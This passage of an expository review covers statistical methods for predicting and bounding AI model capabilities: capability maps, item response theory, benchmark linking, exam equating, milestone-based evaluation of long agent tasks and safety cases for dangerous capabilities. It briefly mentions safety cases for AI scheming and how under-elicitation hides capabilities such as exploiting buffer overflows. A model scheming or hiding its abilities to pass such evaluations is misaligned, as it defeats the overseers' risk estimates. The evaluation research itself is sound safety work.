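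The surface is a Gaussian process, which assumes that scores at nearby points are correlated and that the correlation falls with distance. A common formula for the correlation is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two points and ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls. Suppose scores average 60%, and the model gets 90% on the only capability tested so far. At a distance of ℓ, the correlation is 0.61, so the predicted score is 60 + 0.61 × 30, or 78%. At 2ℓ it is 64%. At 3ℓ it is 60%, the same score the evaluators would have predicted without any tests.

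Afkanpour and colleagues tried the method on 78 mathematical capabilities, with about 109 problems each. They fitted the surface to half the capabilities and checked its predictions on the other half. For OpenAI's o3-mini, both ways of picking capabilities reduced the prediction error at a similar rate, but picking for the whole map reduced the uncertainty faster.

The predictions depend on similar capabilities having similar scores, and the results include some large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, scored between 53% and 79% on six topics in discrete mathematics, but only 1% on a seventh, Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. An evaluator who predicted the seventh score from the average of the other six would have been wrong by about 65 points.

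Some exceptions may come from the test rather than the model. On symmetric polynomials, o1-mini scored 1%, while four other models scored between 48% and 96%. The low score might come from a problem with the format of o1-mini's answers, which would make it a spurious failure in METR's terms. The researchers inspected 180 problems by hand and found that only one of the 159 solutions accepted by the automatic check was wrong, but their sample did not include symmetric polynomials.

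Tests labeled with the same subject can give different scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on number theory problems from MATH, an established benchmark, but 80% on number theory problems that ACE generated. Evaluators who treated the two tests as the same task would start with an error of 20 percentage points, before any error from prediction.

### A low average error

A newer method can make predictions for many tasks from very few answers. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They analysed them with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

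p = σ(α(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α determines how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues give each model a general ability and two narrower ones, and each question has its own weights for the narrower ones.

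The researchers estimated the properties of the questions from 55 models, then treated the other ten as new. For each new model, the program chose the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions, updated its estimate of the model's abilities, and chose again. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks that the model had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. When the program also took into account how many tokens each question required, it reached this accuracy with about 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

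Part of the remaining error is noise in the scores used for checking. Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against 128 questions, so if a model's true success rate were 50%, even a prediction of exactly 50% would miss the measured score by about 3.5 points on average. When the program predicted further questions from a single task it had already sampled, going from 16 to 128 sampled questions reduced its error from 5.5 points to 3.4. On tasks the model had not attempted, the same increase only reduced the error from just under 7 points to just under 6. Some of the error therefore also seems to come from differences between tasks, which more questions from other tasks can't remove.

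An average error of 7 points can also include a very large error on one task. If 111 of the 112 predictions were each wrong by 6.5 points, the last could be wrong by 62 points and the average would still be about 7. Evaluators usually care most about one particular task, often an unusual one, so they need to know how large the worst errors were on similar tasks. In this study, mathematics problems and a reading test called SQuAD were among the hardest tasks to predict. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Predictions may therefore be less reliable when evaluators fine-tune a model for one task and then predict its scores on others.

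The 112 tasks were also new only to the models under test. The program already had data on how difficult each question was, because the other 55 models had answered it. Evaluators don't have this data for a task that no model has attempted. If every earlier model failed a question, the program predicts that the next model will fail too. This rule is usually right, but it can never predict the first success at something no model could do before, which is often what an evaluation of dangerous capabilities is meant to detect.

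Krumdick and colleagues mostly used short questions with clear answers, and they warn that long tasks may need abilities their questions don't measure. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only eight new tasks, the predictions did not get noticeably worse when the model reasoned.

### How the information fades

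The first score in a chain of related tasks is a weaker predictor of each successive score. Suppose that, among comparable models, scores on neighbouring tasks have a correlation of 0.9, and that once evaluators know a model's score on one task, its earlier scores don't help predict later ones. The correlation between the first score and the score n links later is then 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.35 after ten links. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line prediction can explain, which is about 12% after ten links.

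To see the effect on a prediction, suppose comparable models average 60% on each task, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model being tested scores 90% on the first task.

| Links | Correlation with first score | Unexplained variance | Predicted score | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 87% | 9 points |
| 5 | 0.59 | 65% | 78% | 16 points |
| 10 | 0.35 | 88% | 70% | 19 points |
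| 20 | 0.12 | 99% | 64% | 20 points |

The prediction returns to the prior mean, the score that evaluators would have expected before testing this model. Over the next ten links, it would fall by only another 2 points, but the actual scores would vary by 20 points around the average. Evaluators who looked only at the predictions might conclude that the model performs steadily on all the later tasks, when they would have predicted almost the same scores for any other model. They can avoid this mistake by reporting the uncertainty next to each prediction.

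The error in this example levels off only because the evaluators know the average and spread of scores on the final task. If they take these figures from older models, the prediction will tend to be too low for a new model that is better at everything. They may also lack them for a dangerous task that few models have attempted.

A small direct test can be more accurate than a long chain of inference. If the true success rate is near 50%, ten runs of the final task would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 19 for a prediction from a perfectly measured score ten links away. Testing the model on a task near the end of the chain also reduces the error. If evaluators measured the ninth link accurately, only 19% of the variance at the tenth would remain unexplained.

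The assumption that dependence passes only through neighbours may be too pessimistic for language models. Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their data, and a general ability like this would connect distant tasks directly. Suppose the correlation between neighbours were 0.9, with 0.7 due to general ability and only the other 0.2 fading with distance. However long the chain, the correlation would never fall below 0.7, and no more than about half of the variance would be unexplained. Evaluators could test this by checking whether correlations in past results keep falling as tasks get further apart.

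### Placing different tests on one scale

Evaluators often have to compare models that never took the same test. Old tests become too easy to separate the best models, and older models fail nearly everything on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by linking tests through models that took more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that

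score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is larger for tests whose questions are all about equally hard. The formula has the same form as the one for single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole tests, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Suppose α is 1 for two tests, and model A scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 1 unit above the difficulty of the old test and 1 unit below that of the new test, so the new test is 2 units harder. Model B came out later, took only the new test, and scored 50%. Its capability therefore equals the difficulty of the new test, which is 1 unit above model A's capability. The formula also predicts that model B would score 88% on the old test. In practice, evaluators have to estimate α as well, so to place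 a new test they need at least two models with different capabilities that took both tests.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would have more benchmarks in common. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models got unexpectedly high or low capability estimates.

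The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope α. Without a fixed reference, evaluators could not compare fits from different months. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index fixes its scale with two models instead. Gringras and Salahshoor report that it assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

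Even when two points on the scale are fixed, each new fit uses all the data, so new results can change the estimate for an old model that nobody has retested. Later evidence can therefore correct an earlier error, whereas a strict chain carries the error into every later estimate. But evaluators who compare a new model with an old one should take both figures from the same fit.

Ho and colleagues found that changing the reference test made little difference to the scale. They also refitted the scale 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random, and the estimated progress of the best models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data. They are less confident in their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on these and scores near zero give little information about exactly how hard a test is. They think these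 estimates are probably too high. Their error bars show how far one value can move before the overall misfit rises by 5%, so they aren't confidence intervals.

A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The scale may be accurate on average but still poorly estimate a model's score on one specialised test. The scale also uses many scores from outside sources, which don't always use the same scaffold for every model. If evaluators elicit the shared models poorly on a new test, the test will look harder than it is, and the scale will predict too low a score on it for later models.

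### How linking errors add up

Suppose evaluators link eleven tests in a row by estimating the difference in difficulty between each pair of neighbouring tests, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance after ten links is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 and the standard deviation is √22.5, or about 4.7 points. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of links because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

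If each link also makes the later test look 0.5 points too hard, the errors add up to 5 points after ten links because they all have the same sign. This bias is only a third as large as the random error in a single link, but after ten links it exceeds the accumulated random error.

| Links | Random error, 1.5 points per link | Shared bias, 0.5 points per link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
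| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

More data would reduce the random error but not the bias. With four times as many independent results per link, the random error after ten links would fall from 4.7 to 2.4 points, but the bias would still be 5 points. The random errors may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, because the same models often connect several pairs of tests. If the errors of any two links had a correlation of 0.1, the total random error after ten links would be 6.5 points instead of 4.7. The recursion for elicitation settings would give a worst case of 15 points, because a new link removes none of the earlier errors.

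Shared bias could easily arise between AI benchmarks, for example if developers train their models more intensively for widely reported tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test doesn't rule out a small bias that would matter over many links.

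### Evidence from exams

Organisations that run large exams have studied this problem for decades. They use a new version of the exam each time to stop questions from leaking, then convert the scores to a common scale, which is called equating. Often some people in each group also answer a common set of questions, called an anchor test, which shows whether one group is stronger or one version harder. These shared questions connect the groups of people, much as shared models connect different sets of questions in the Epoch index.

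Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, concludes that after many conversions the accumulated error may no longer be negligible compared with the ordinary measurement error in a person's score. Guo also derives a recursive formula that needs only summary statistics from past exams to calculate the accumulated random error. Evaluators could track accumulated error across a chain of benchmarks in a similar way, though they would have to derive a formula for their own linking method.

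In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) examined data from 44 administrations of the SAT, an American college admissions test. When they connected each new version to only one old version, the converted scores moved further from the official ones as the chain grew longer. They explain the drift as a random walk, in which each conversion adds a random step, producing the square-root growth in the table. However, they did not observe the equating error directly, and the official scores were also produced by equating.

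In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared four ways to link the newest of four exams to the oldest. Wiberg could measure the error because the test-takers were simulated, with 500 simulations under each of 39 sets of conditions. The direct link always had the smallest error and bias, and the chain through both intermediate exams always had the largest. With real data from the Swedish college admissions test, all four gave similar results, probably because the score distributions were already very similar.

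The advice to use a direct link is harder to follow with AI models. Exam boards can reuse an anchor test years later because people's abilities change slowly. A current model might get nearly every question right on a test from five years ago, and a model from that time might get nearly every question wrong on a current test. Neither result helps much in estimating how much harder the newer test is, so evaluators have to link the two through intermediate tests.

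They can still use several links at each step. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, found that linking a new exam to more than one old version gave more consistent scores and could help prevent drift. The joint fit behind the Epoch index has a similar advantage because most benchmarks share models with several others.

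### Checking a scale with a loop

Evaluators can look for linking errors by connecting two tests through different intermediate tests and comparing the results. They can also follow a chain of links that returns to the starting test. Each score should then convert to itself, so any difference must come from the links. Gafni and Melamed used such circular chains in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models* to estimate equating error.

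Some disagreement between routes is normal. If two separate routes have two links each, and each link has a random error of 1.5 points, the difference between the routes has a standard deviation of 3 points. A gap of more than about 6 points would suggest a problem other than chance. For two routes of ten links each, the gap would have to exceed 13 points, so the check works best on short routes.

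If the routes agree well enough, evaluators can average them. *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating* (Battauz, 2011) describes an efficient way to do this and derives the standard error of the average. Averaging two independent routes of ten links would reduce the random error from 4.7 points to 3.4, but it would not reduce a 5-point bias shared by both routes.

Agreement between the routes does not rule out such a shared bias. Suppose evaluators elicit every model poorly on test C and therefore judge it to be 6 points harder than it is. The direct link from A to C and the route through B are then both 6 points too high, so they agree. A circular chain also misses the bias, because the link into C adds 6 points and the link out of C subtracts them, so the chain still returns to its starting score. Any error that belongs to a test rather than to a particular link cancels in this way.

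Comparing a short route with a long one can reveal a bias that grows with each link. With a bias of 0.5 points per link, a route of ten links would differ from a route of two by 4 points on average. But the random errors in the twelve links would give this difference a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so evaluators would have to combine several independent loops to detect the bias. To find an error in test C itself, they would need new evidence about C, such as results from rerunning some of the shared models on it with much more thorough elicitation.

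## Starting the model partway through a long task

Evaluators can also estimate a model's success on a long task by testing it on the parts. They divide the task into stages at milestones, prepare a starting state for each stage, and let the model attempt only that stage.

### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) for tasks that models almost never complete. If a model succeeds once in 400 runs, evaluators need 400 complete runs on average to see one success. But if the task has two stages and the model passes each of them one time in 20, a few dozen short runs will usually show successes at both. Multiplying the two rates gives the same 1/400.

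For n milestones, the estimate is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete. The formula assumes that the model can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the given order. The prepared states must also resemble those the model would reach by itself. Phuong and colleagues prepared them from a human-written solution to the earlier stages.

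The product is more precise than a direct estimate. With 100 complete runs of the two-stage task, the direct estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, twice the success rate. With 100 runs of each stage, the product's standard deviation is 0.16 points. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a task this way never increases the variance, provided the milestones are necessary and each stage gets as many runs as the whole task would have had. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact one.

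However, errors in the separate rates multiply. Suppose a task has five stages and the model passes each one half the time, so its true success rate is 3.1%. With 100 runs per stage, each measured rate has a random error of about 5 points. These errors partly cancel, and the product has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If an unsuitable prompt makes every rate 5 points too low, the errors don't cancel and the product falls to 1.8%. The same 5-point error distorts the estimate more when the rates are low. If a model passes each of four stages 10% of the time and evaluators measure 5%, they will estimate one success in 160,000 runs when the true rate is one in 10,000.

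Phuong and colleagues had a fallback method for milestones that the model never passed, but a small bias in this method can compound badly. The model proposes several possible next messages, a program ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. Picking the message in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top-ranked message halves it. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a trivial task in which GPT-3.5 had to keep doubling a number. The model completed the task in 96% of ordinary runs, but the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, about what eight halvings would give.

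### Ten tasks, tested whole and in parts

Højmark and colleagues also compared the milestone method with complete runs of ten short tasks. In one, the model had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. In another, it had to solve a puzzle in each file to find the next. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times. They started the later stages from randomly chosen runs in which the model had passed the previous milestone, so the model continued from its own work.

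They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the second method, only the final answer counted. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of milestones. The upper limit is the top of the 97.5% interval for the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, final answer |
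|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
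| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

The estimates average 44%. Under strict grading, the average success rate was close to that, at 46%, and only one task's rate fell outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, the average was 58%, and seven of the ten rates were above the upper limits of their intervals. Two of the seven were above by less than two points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs, but the scavenger hunt and the freon task were above by more than 25 points.

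Most of the gap comes from runs in which the model reached the right answer without making all the expected submissions. Sometimes it took another route. In one problem, it calculated in marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour the researchers expected. It also sometimes guessed a program's output without running the program. A model that solves a stage but does not submit the result also fails under strict grading, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers recorded milestones.

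Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method. They expect it to understate success more on complex tasks, such as debugging a large program, where the model could fix the faults in many orders. Nine of the ten tasks also had success rates of at least 20%, whereas evaluators mainly need the method for rates far below that, where checking it would take many complete runs.

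The one task with a low success rate, modifying a program twice, also shows how much the prepared state matters. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality solutions. Starting the second stage from these solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict success rate of 1% is too uncertain to show which estimate was better, because it is based on a single success and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%.

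### What a failure erases

The milestone method estimates the chance of success in one run, but someone who wants an agent to complete a dangerous task can try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean sheet, a record with no successes, implies about a campaign of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone.

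The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, every failure sends it back to the beginning, as may happen to an intruder whom a security team detects and locks out. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone. For example, an account it has opened stays open when its next step fails.

Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent has a 10% chance of passing each, and it gets 100 attempts. Under full reset, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is less than 1%. Under full retention, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is over 99%.

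Both cases have a simple upper bound. Under full reset, a successful campaign must end with an unbroken run of successes at all k milestones. This run can end at attempt k at the earliest and attempt B at the latest, so it has B − k + 1 possible positions. The chance of success in any one position is at most the product of the milestone probabilities, p₁p₂…pₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

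P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Under full retention, the successes can come at any k of the B attempts, with failures in between. There are B!/(k!(B − k)!) ways to choose these attempts, a number usually written C(B, k). Each choice again has a probability of at most p₁p₂…pₖ, so

P(completion) ≤ C(B, k) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

With *k* = 4 milestones and *B* = 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 under full reset and about 3.9 million under full retention. Many tasks fall between these two cases because the agent saves its progress only at certain checkpoints. If the checkpoints divide the task into *a* segments, the multiplier is C(*B* − *k* + *a*, *a*), which gives 4,753 for two segments of two milestones each.

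### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply these bounds to a result from Phuong and colleagues. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the bounds to estimate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

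If the milestone probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p₁)¹⁰(1 − p₂)¹⁰(1 − p₃)¹⁰(1 − p₄)¹⁰. At 97.5% confidence, evaluators can rule out any combination of probabilities that makes this chance less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are equal. At that maximum, (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p is 8.8% and the product is about 1 in 16,600.

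Under full reset, the bound stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, so the record covers 169 attempts. The bound is slightly too high because it doesn't account for attempts that the agent wastes in failed runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the figure to 185 with a computer search over all the remaining combinations. At 186, equal probabilities of 8.8% give a risk just over 1%.

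Under full retention, C(B, 4) must be at most 166. It is 126 for nine attempts and 210 for ten, so the simple bound covers up to nine attempts. An exact calculation gives a worst-case risk of 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the record covers up to ten.

Evaluators who wrongly assume full reset could therefore badly underestimate the agent's chance of completing the task. If the agent kept its progress and passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, it would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. On a computer, files and accounts usually survive a failed step, so evaluators should assume full retention unless they can show that a failure erases the agent's progress.

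The next table shows the largest number of attempts that a clean sheet covers, changing one number at a time. It uses the simple bound for full reset and the exact calculation for full retention.

| Setting | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| Four milestones, ten failures at each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
| Five failures at each | 15 | 6 |
| Twenty failures at each | 2,427 | 19 |
| Forty failures at each | 37,061 | 37 |
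| Three milestones | 8 | 4 |
| Six milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
| 0.1% risk | 19 | 6 |
| 10% risk | 1,663 | 20 |

Doubling the amount of testing roughly halves the upper limit on each of the four probabilities, so the limit on their product falls by a factor of almost 16. The number of attempts covered rises by nearly the same factor under full reset, but only about doubles under full retention.

The number of milestones has an even larger effect. Sixty failures cover 49 attempts under full reset if the task has three milestones, but 222,455 if it has six. Evaluators could therefore make a model look far safer just by dividing the same task into more milestones. The extra assurance is justified only if each new milestone is a separate obstacle. If evaluators split one hard step into two that always succeed or fail together, they count the same difficulty twice.

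### Dividing the tests among the milestones

If the agent fails every test, the result is most informative when evaluators have divided the tests equally among the milestones that limit the agent. When the success probabilities pᵢ are small, nᵢ failures at milestone i contribute about nᵢpᵢ to the evidence against those probabilities. For a fixed total of evidence, the upper limit on the product of the pᵢ is roughly proportional to 1/(n₁n₂…nₖ), and dividing the tests equally minimizes this limit. With forty tests divided 20, 10, 5 and 5, the limit would be nearly twice as high as with ten at each milestone.

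Not every milestone limits the agent, however. Suppose the agent saves its progress after the third of four milestones, and the target risk corresponds to a 1% chance of success at each. The agent needs about a million attempts to pass the first three in a row, but only about 100 to pass the last. If it has 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the last milestone once it gets there. Testing that milestone then adds almost nothing, and evaluators should divide nearly all their tests among the first three. If the agent has far fewer than 100 attempts, all four milestones should get equal shares of the tests. With about 200 attempts, the last should get roughly half as many tests as each of the others.

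Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the target success probabilities become small and the number of attempts becomes large, any method that needs close to the fewest possible tests must approach this division. For a small campaign, the best division may be slightly unequal. Evaluators must fix the numbers before they see any results. If they add tests or drop a milestone afterwards, or accept a record with one success, the 97.5% confidence no longer holds without a new calculation.

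The total number of tests again depends on how much progress a failure erases. To show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task carry a risk of at most 0.01%, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. Under full reset, the number of tests grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so a campaign 10,000 times as long needs only ten times as many tests. Under full retention, it grows in direct proportion to the number of attempts. These figures exclude the work of preparing the states.

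### When one hidden factor decides every attempt

All of these results rely on an assumption that the tests do not check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires the success probabilities measured from prepared states to be at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign.

A two-milestone example from the paper shows why the words "whatever has happened earlier" are essential. Suppose a hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign, such as whether the user has given the agent a password that works at both milestones. The factor is favourable in a fraction r of campaigns, where every attempt succeeds, and in the rest every attempt fails. Evaluators who start a fresh campaign for each test will measure a success rate of r at both milestones and calculate a probability of r² for completing the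 task. But the agent completes the task whenever the factor is favourable, so the true probability is r.

If r is 10%, the true risk is 10%, but multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1%. With four milestones, the product would be 0.01%, a thousand times too low. Each measured rate is correct as an average over campaigns, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer because an agent that has passed the first milestone must be in a favourable campaign, so it is certain to pass the next one.

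The same problem could undermine the example with forty failures. If each test came from a fresh campaign and a hidden factor decided the result, the failures would show only that r is at most 8.8%. A single campaign of four attempts could then have an 8.8% risk, far above the 1% target, under either full reset or full retention. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain that Bishop and Povyakalo reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about software made of several components. If the system fails only when all the components fail together, and their failures can depend on each other in any way, separate tests of the components give no better guarantee than the same number of tests of the whole system.

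The tests can also share a hidden factor. If a fault in the scaffold makes all forty runs fail, they provide no more evidence than one run. Reusing a prompt from an earlier task creates a similar risk, because a weak prompt would lower performance at every stage. A user with a better prompt could then exceed the measured rates at every milestone, which would violate the transport assumption.

### Other routes and different states

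The bounds also fail if the agent can reach the goal without passing the milestones in order. Suppose a shortcut that the evaluators did not foresee works with a probability of 0.1% per attempt. Over 169 attempts, the agent would have about a 16% chance of succeeding through the shortcut alone, and the forty tests might never have let it try the shortcut. Skipping a single milestone causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the probability of success is 8.8% at each milestone, the agent is about eleven times as likely to complete the task in one pass when three milestones are necessary as when four are.

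An agent may also improve during a campaign. An agent that reads its notes after each failure could pass a milestone on the fifth attempt that it would never pass on the first. The agents that saved skills in the experiment by Devarajan and colleagues could learn from failed attempts this way. The transport assumption allows such learning only if the rates from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rate at its best. Even a supposed full reset may leave something behind, such as a file with a half-working program.

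Prepared states can be better or worse than those the agent would reach. Starting from a better state tends to make evaluators overestimate the risk, which is safe when they want to set an upper limit, but starting from a worse one may make that limit too low. Even a human-written solution may be a worse start, because the agent might find it harder to continue than its own program.

Evaluators can test parts of the transport assumption. They could start each stage from several kinds of prepared state, including the model's own work where it exists, and check whether any of them raises the success rate. They could also let some runs continue after a success. If the model passes the second milestone more often in these runs than from a prepared state, the cause may be a hidden factor or a better starting state. To check for learning, they could give the model several consecutive attempts at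 one milestone without clearing its memory.

None of these comparisons is very informative if every run fails. If a model has never passed the first milestone, evaluators can't start it on the second from its own work. They could run the same checks on an easier version of the task, or start from states that a more capable model reached, but they would have to assume that the results carry over to the original task and model.

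## Whether a chain can show that a capability is absent

An absence claim sets an upper limit on how often a model can succeed at a task with stated resources. For example, a developer might claim that a criminal group with one month and $50,000 of computing power could not get a model to break into a certain type of industrial controller in more than 20% of attempts. Failure in every test run establishes this claim only if the tests represent the real danger, the elicitation comes close to the model's best performance, the failures are not due to chance, and the result still holds once people use the model.

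### The parts of the argument

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries set out such arguments in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper stresses that engineers maintain a safety case for as long as the system exists. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an AI model using an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries.

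*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it, step by step, with claims that evaluators can test. The first step is to choose a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, the AI model helps someone with little expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can't test this directly, so they use proxy tasks, here exercises in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. They set a threshold based on how people of known skill perform, run the model on the tasks, and argue that if it scores below the threshold, this risk model is not a concern.

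Each step depends on a further claim. The exercises must predict success in real attacks, the threshold must separate the two levels of skill, and the evaluators must elicit the model as thoroughly as the attacker would. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on, or a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities. Some claims remain unsupported assumptions, including that the template covers every important cause of under-elicitation.

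An error inherited from an earlier task is one such cause, and the template's test for good elicitation might not reveal it. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until spurious failures stop and further work brings little improvement. In the earlier two-strategy example, evaluators who refined the wrong strategy would have met this standard almost immediately.

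The template also contains an inference between related tasks. Developers test the least demanding attacks, and if the model can't help with those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is reasonable if the attacks have a clear order of difficulty for the model. But models can have very uneven abilities, as Afkanpour and colleagues found in mathematics. A model might likewise fail at an attack that people find easy and succeed at one they find hard.

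Developers can shorten the argument if the harm requires several capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes graphing which capabilities depend on which others, then designing tests for them. If every route to the harm requires a particular capability, showing that the model lacks it is enough. Evaluators could then choose the necessary capability they can test most directly, even if it isn't the most dangerous.

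### Whether failures can set an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators can't establish upper bounds on capabilities by observing behaviour, however thorough they are. They have no principled way to know whether they have elicited a model's best performance. In one early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in programs. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. An evaluator who took the first score as close to the model's best would have underestimated it by at least 66 percentage points.

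Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests of component skills can show that a model lacks the whole capability. A model that narrowly fails every component might learn what it needs from information it finds during the task. Such learning would also undermine the milestone method, because a model tested on one stage can't use what it learned in the others.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators need to consider only what people could elicit. If the evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and still find none, they have grounds to conclude that the model doesn't add to the risk. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall far short of this standard, and that evaluators might never match a state with large resources. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training or by fine-tuning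 the model, but they lose it if attackers steal the weights.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues for upper bounds and defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, constructs a similar task, elicits the model's performance on it, and extrapolates to the deployment. To cover misuse, the testers who act as attackers (the red team) must be at least as dangerous as the people they represent. For example, a hundred full-time contractors might outnumber the likely lone terrorists and be individually more skilled.

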